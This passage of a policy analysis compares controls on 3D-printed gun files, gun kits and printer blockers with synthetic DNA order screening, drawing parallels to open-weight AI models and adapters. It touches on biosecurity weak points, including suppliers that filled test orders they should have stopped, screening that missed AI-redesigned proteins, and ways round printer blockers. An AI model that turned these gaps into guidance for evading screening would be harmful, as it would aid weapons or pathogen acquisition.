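Legal pressure therefore changed how the company distributes its files. But the screening covers only the first copy, and an approved customer in Texas can send the file to someone in Newark. That would be a crime in New Jersey, but the police might never find out about it.

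Other states have since passed similar laws. California allows lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute gun-making code to unlicensed people, and it widened this law in 2025. In New York, it was still legal in May 2025 to share files for a device that turns a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun, according to Hoylman-Sigal, Bragg and Rosenthal (2025), who wanted to ban this. A New York law of May 2026 now covers the sale, distribution and unlawful possession of gun blueprints, according to the trade news report *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. No one seems to have published download counts from before and after any of these laws, so their effect on the supply of files is unknown.

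### Thingiverse and the Manhattan district attorney

Prosecutors have also pressed companies directly. In March 2025 Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, wrote to the printer maker Creality, asking it to install software that recognises gun parts, remove gun files from its cloud service and ban illegal weapons in its user agreement (Davenport, 2025, *Manhattan DA calls on 3D printing companies*).

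Investigators then found hundreds of weapon files on Thingiverse, one of the largest sites for sharing designs for 3D printers, ABC News (2025) reported. In July Bragg announced that Thingiverse would remove working gun models. Thingiverse's terms already banned weapons, as the gun-rights site Bearing Arms objected in *Did New York D.A. Really Convince a Website to Ban Firearm Files?* (2025), but the site had not enforced the ban well and now promised better moderation.

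As on Thingiverse, outsiders found files on Hugging Face that the site's own rules prohibited. Gun files are easier for Thingiverse to detect, though, because a gun file, unlike an adapter, describes a shape that a program can compare with known gun parts, even if the uploader calls the file "test".

Nobody has published figures on where Thingiverse's users went. People determined to print a gun probably already know of specialist sites, so the removals mainly affect those who would have come across the files while browsing.

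### Kits and the 2022 federal rule

US law treats a gun's frame or receiver, its central part, as a firearm in itself. Kit makers sold this part unfinished and argued that it was not yet a firearm. They could then mail kits to customers without serial numbers or background checks.

A federal rule that took effect in August 2022 closed this gap for kits that buyers can readily turn into a working gun. Sellers of these kits must have a licence, mark the frame with a serial number, keep records and carry out background checks.

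A Texas judge struck down the rule in 2023, but the Supreme Court kept it in force during the appeal. On 26 March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Court upheld it 7–2. The challengers had argued that the law could never cover kits or unfinished frames. The Court disagreed because some kits need very little work to finish, but it did not decide how complete a kit must be for the law to cover it. Makers can still argue that a particular product falls outside the rule. A government can also rewrite the rule without going to court, and in February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the gun rules issued under President Biden.

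The decision did not deal with printable gun files. *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, in the *Syracuse Law Review*, notes that the decision left open whether blueprint code is more like speech or a gun part.

### Did the kit rules reduce ghost guns?

In 2017 police told federal authorities about roughly 1,600 privately made guns that they had recovered in crimes. By 2023 the yearly figure was almost 27,500, according to Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*. Most of the increase came before the rule:

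| Year | Guns reported | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 19,300 | not shown |
| 2022 | about 25,800 | +34% |
| 2023 | about 27,500 | +7% |

The slowdown is consistent with the rule working, but it is weak evidence. Police often recover a gun long after someone built it, so many of the guns in the 2023 figure probably came from kits sold before the rule. Police were also still learning to recognise and report these guns, which pushes the totals up. Cities were suing kit makers at the same time. Polymer80, once the largest of them, closed in 2024.

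California, which passed its own restrictions on kits in 2022, has figures for a longer period. Ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell by 17% in 2025 and were 37% below their 2021 level, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Together, these numbers imply a fall of about 24% between 2021 and 2024:

1 − (0.63 ÷ 0.83) ≈ 0.24

The national total rose by more than 40% over the first two of those years. That contrast is the best evidence that restricting kits helped. The fall in 2025 is weaker evidence, because gun homicides in California fell by 19% that year and police may have recovered fewer guns overall. The share of crime guns that are ghost guns would be a better measure.

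California's count should include printed guns, since they have no serial numbers either. If so, the 37% already reflects any switch from kits to printing. It does not account for people who bought ordinary guns instead, and 42% of the crime guns that California traced in 2025 came from dealers in other states.

### Whether printed guns replaced kits

By 2024 printed guns had not replaced kits, although they were becoming more common. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety found that recoveries of printed guns in some 20 major cities rose from about 30 in 2020 to a little over 300 in 2024. Even allowing for the cities Everytown didn't cover, this is a small share of the printed and kit-built guns recovered nationally, which number in the tens of thousands a year. Federal figures don't separate the two types. New York's new law requires police to report the printed guns they recover,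 which should help show how common they are.

One person with a printer can supply guns to many others, just as one person who uploads an altered model can supply it to many users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on printers, describes a San Jose teenager who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. It also includes a statement from the bill's author about a police raid in Santa Rosa that found three printers and 167 guns. That example can mislead, because 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers, which suggests that they were factory-made.

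### What a seller and a host can control

The kit rule had an advantage that no file law has, because a kit seller handles every gun's parts.

| | Kit seller | File host |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Parts for one gun | A design for any number of guns |
| What the company knows | Payment details and a delivery address | Perhaps an account or a location |
| Possible check | Background check at every sale | Screening before the first download |
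| After the company closes | Stock gradually runs out | Existing copies still work |

The difference matters most for repeat use. Someone who wants ten guns from kits has to pass the seller's checks ten times or place one large, conspicuous order. To print ten guns, they only have to pass the file host's checks once or get a copy from someone who has the file.

A hub that offers model adapters is in the same position as a site that hosts printable gun files. The AI business most like a seller of gun-part kits is a hosted "nudify" service, which processes each picture and takes payment for it. Rules that require checks at every transaction therefore suit hosted services much better than downloads.

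### Printers that refuse to print guns

Lawmakers have now begun to regulate home 3D printers. Washington State considered requiring printers to block gun parts, but New York was the first state to enact such a rule, in May 2026. California followed in September.

A program called a slicer normally divides a digital model of an object into layers and writes instructions, which the printer's built-in software (its firmware) carries out. A blocker could run in the firmware and check every job, or the printer could accept jobs only from an approved slicer that does the checking. Either way, the blocker would compare the object's shape and dimensions with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. This examines what the owner is using the machine for, which location checks on AI chips don't do.

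The two states' bans on selling 3D printers without gun-blocking technology haven't taken effect, and it isn't certain that they will. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a working group has a year to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to write rules. The sales ban begins a year after that, in about 2029. If the working group decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the process stops until the group decides that it is.

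California's bill became much weaker in the legislature. The June version set a date of December 2029 for the sales ban and made it a crime to disable a blocker to make guns. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), drops both provisions. The state must instead wait for ASTM International, a private standards body, to publish a standard showing that blocking is feasible. Officials then have two years to write their rules, and the ban follows a year later. If ASTM published just before the cutoff of July 2029, the ban might not start until 2032. If ASTM publishes no standard by the cutoff, the state can stop checking for one.

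3D printer makers could start blocking gun printing sooner by doing it voluntarily, as twenty prosecutors asked Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to do in June 2026 (Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, 2026, *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies*).

### False matches and open-source software

Julian Chultarsky, who works for a company that sells shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is ready to use. Bill Decker chairs the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' legislation, but he told Lieb that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere.

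Matching known shapes is the easy part. Rory Mir of the digital-rights group EFF warned that a stricter blocker would also reject harmless pipes and wall hangers. The problem is worse than it sounds because so few print jobs are for guns. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one job in 10,000 is for a gun part, and that a blocker catches 95% of those but wrongly stops 1% of all other jobs. The share of blocked jobs that really are gun parts is

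(0.0001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

or less than 1%. For every gun part it stopped, the blocker would stop about 105 ordinary objects. To be right even half the time, it could wrongly stop only about one ordinary job in 10,000.

A filter would work much better on image-editing apps. In AI Forensics' test on Hugging Face, about 61% of requests sought to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. With the same error rates, more than 99% of the requests a filter blocked there would be abusive. The share of abusive requests may be lower on other apps, but the comparison shows why a filter can suit one service and not another.

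The other difficulty is that many printers use open-source firmware or slicers, which anyone can alter, so an owner could install a version without the blocker. A manufacturer could prevent this by locking the printer to its own software, but that would shut out lawful open-source programs and let the manufacturer decide what its customers can use. Checking designs on a remote server would be harder to bypass, but would expose people's private work. EFF adds that people can build a printer from widely available parts.

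California's rule exempts 3D printers that people already own (Udinmwen, 2026, *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). Decker estimates that there are more than 3 million printers worldwide. These will eventually wear out, so a rule on sales could slowly take effect, but only for owners who don't replace their printer's software.

A blocker on a 3D printer would still stop some people, particularly teenagers who download a well-known design and press "print". A filter in the software that runs AI models at home would also stop some people, but it would be at a disadvantage. Gun parts have recognisable shapes that a printer blocker can detect, whereas an AI filter can't tell from a picture whether the person shown consented to it.

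### Are functional files speech?

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and Defense Distributed argues that its files are speech. Engineers can study, discuss and change a design file, as they can a printed blueprint. If a state can ban a file because it is useful for making something dangerous, the same reasoning could apply to much other software. New Jersey argues that a buyer can feed the file to a printer without understanding it, so the file works more like a machine part than a book.

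In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that the First Amendment doesn't cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". It did not decide that all gun files fall into this category. Defense Distributed had not explained what its various files expressed or to whom, and had turned down a chance to add details, so the court dismissed the case.

Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expression to qualify as speech under the First Amendment. They say the lower court's ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026), and the justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case.

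A government may be able to restrict code even if it counts as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the digital locks on DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did.

This bears on any American law against distributing adapters. People can't read ideas in an adapter's weights, so the weights look more functional than a gun design. But adapters exist to make pictures, which are often protected speech. A ban limited to adapters made for CSAM would be much easier to defend than a ban on every adapter that reproduces a real person's likeness, because the broader ban would also cover satire.

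The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so a site can still choose to remove files, but there are limits on how officials can press it to do so. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may try to persuade companies but may not threaten them to suppress speech. A prosecutor can show Thingiverse or Hugging Face files that break the site's rules and ask for their removal. If the files count as speech, threatening the company with an unrelated investigation for refusing would probably be unlawful.

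## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone could use an open-weight model to design a dangerous genetic sequence in private, but using it to cause harm takes more work than printing a gun from a file at home. The sequence must be made into physical DNA before it can make anyone ill, and laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order.

Screening DNA orders is a control applied after a model has produced a design and before the design can cause harm. It works the same way whether the design came from a hosted model, an uncensored one or a textbook. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have used the Evo family of models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Those researchers still had to make the DNA before they could test the designs.

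### What a supplier checks

Screening has three parts. Software compares the ordered sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. It also keeps a record that investigators can consult.

An order that matches a dangerous sequence is weak evidence of misuse on its own, because vaccine researchers order some of the same sequences. But they can usually explain their work and name an institution that will confirm it. A false match therefore only delays an honest customer, whereas a 3D printer that misidentifies a pipe as a gun barrel blocks the job entirely. Europe's licensing rules for buyers of explosives ingredients also check both the product and the buyer.

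Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA on their own initiative. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, and in the mid-2000s private groups developed screening software in response to such risks. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

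### The American rules

In April 2024 the White House science office made it a condition of federal life sciences funding that laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met its screening standards (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The first stage, planned for 26 April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. A second stage would have lowered the minimum to 50 in October 2026.

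Nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. It took 18 months. The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. Anyone spending federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside the laboratory) from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

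- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders to federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years.

The main improvement is outside checking of suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and run realistic tests of suppliers and screening services. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

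The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and applies only to people who receive federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Private individuals are also exempt, so they can buy from unapproved suppliers that a federally funded virologist will not be allowed to use. This coverage fits the risk poorly, even if many suppliers choose to screen everybody.

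A future administration could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). The Commerce Department would write the rules. A House bill, H.R. 10197, also has support from both parties. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if they are not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

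Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole US market, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They have a commercial reason to, since they pay for screening and some competitors don't. California lawmakers have considered a state bill, but The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues for a single federal standard because people could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

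The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, sellers, including online marketplaces, would have to verify each customer's identity and affiliation, assess their "legitimate need", record every transaction, and refuse and report suspicious ones. Benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Health ministers held only a first debate on this regulation in June 2026, though they agreed a position on a companion directive about modified microbes, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

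Since October 2024, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) has set out what the British government expects of suppliers, buyers and the makers of benchtop synthesis machines, but following it is voluntary. In August 2026, ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

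| Rule | Whom it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Yes, in stages until October 2027 |
| US Senate bill | Gene synthesis companies generally | No, not passed |
| EU Biotech Act | Sellers of listed biotechnology products | No, still a proposal in June 2026 |
| UK guidance | Suppliers, buyers and makers of machines | No, voluntary |

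### How well suppliers screen

Zakaria and colleagues report a 2024 test of the voluntary system in which researchers placed orders that suppliers should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Thirteen of the suppliers belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening. Twelve of those 13 filled the orders (92%), as did 24 of the other 25 (96%). Thirteen companies are too few to reveal a modest difference between members and non-members, but membership clearly did not guarantee that a supplier would stop the orders.

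The test shows why NIST's tests under the new American policy matter more than a supplier's statement that it screens orders. Suppliers may perform differently under that policy, since those that fail NIST's tests could lose access to federally funded customers.

Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening programs could miss proteins that AI had redesigned. Updated versions caught most of them. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a harder follow-up test of four updated programs. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

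Updates to screening software take effect for every later order that passes through it, unlike a new version of an open-weight model. But screening companies will have to keep updating their programs as design tools improve, and Horvitz sees an urgent need for new methods.

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing how they work. The mark could help a supplier establish where a design came from. But people who run models locally can choose one that adds no mark, so a missing mark wouldn't show that an order is safe.

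A British analysis cited in *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) found that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. The figure is uncertain because it depends on how likely a deliberate outbreak is and how much screening lowers the odds. Such attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to check either number.

### Where a refused customer could go

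Suppliers have traditionally drawn up their own lists of sequences of concern. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warned in 2024 that a customer refused by one company might therefore succeed at another. NIST's common list should make this less likely among approved American suppliers.

It won't reach most of the world's suppliers directly. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, or under 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. These are also counts of companies, and sales are far more concentrated. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has long estimated that its own members have about 80% of world capacity, but the 2024 test suggests that a member's sales shouldn't automatically count as well screened.

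Market share is a less useful measure for DNA screening than for drug control. Removing 80% of the methamphetamine supply would be a huge success because the harm depends on the quantity sold, but with a dangerous pathogen, one filled order might be enough to cause the harm.

Reporting partly makes up for this. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a supplier chosen at random would catch a dangerous order with a probability of

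0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

If suppliers only refuse such orders, the customer can try another supplier, but if they also report them, the authorities learn of 72% of these customers from their first order. A person searching model hubs for an adapter takes no comparable risk, because failed searches are not reported.

Because a malicious buyer wouldn't choose a supplier at random, Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave enough uncertainty that the buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The American policy works slightly against this aim, because the government will publish its list of approved suppliers, which laboratories need in order to comply.

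Suppliers that don't screen can also charge less and deliver faster, which attracts ordinary customers as well and puts companies that do screen at a disadvantage. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting such suppliers on basic checks with free or subsidised tools, since demanding the most advanced methods immediately could drive them away altogether.

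Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the size of the American market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening so they can keep selling there. This is plausible, since Hugging Face changed its terms worldwide after pressure from Australia, a much smaller market. But the American market gives no incentive to suppliers that sell only at home or in countries without screening rules.

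### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser could let its owner make DNA without an outside supplier. The new American policy therefore requires newly sold machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This resembles the gun-blocking technology that New York and California want in 3D printers. It should be easier to apply to DNA machines, because their buyers are mostly laboratories and are far fewer than hobbyists with printers.

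Machines already in use are exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require it, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the existing machines remain a risk. Because the machines need fresh chemicals, manufacturers keep some contact with their owners. A manufacturer could offer owners an upgrade, or in principle stop supplying those who refuse it.

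### How hard the laboratory work is

Someone who has the right DNA still needs the skill to use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could supply that skill. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

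Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

More participants in the AI group than in the other group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their chance of success. Participants with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

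For screening, the more important result may be that 144 of the 153 people failed, although Hong and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as a failure. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which somebody working at home would have to obtain. But they had only eight weeks, and the models they used are now more than a year old. Newer models may be better at getting a beginner through a procedure they can explain, so the trial needs repeating.

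Screening matters more for stopping trained virologists than beginners, who are likely to fail in the laboratory even with the right DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the American policy will lead companies to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for skilled people acting alone to get what they need. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both deliberate and natural outbreaks.

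### Why images and code have no equivalent step

Screening DNA orders still works after someone has fine-tuned a model on virus data left out of its original training, because that person still needs the physical DNA, which the model can't produce. A supplier can also tell far more from an order than a model hub can from an adapter's weights.

A fake sexual image is finished when the model produces it. The person who made it can show it to classmates on a phone without ordering a part or sending a design to a factory.

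Malicious code doesn't need a factory either, so it can run as soon as the model has written it. The next party able to stop it is usually the intended victim. An attacker may first rent a server or register a web address, but the spammers whom Levchenko and colleagues studied replaced both cheaply. Server orders also look much the same whether the customer is planning an attack or opening an online shop.
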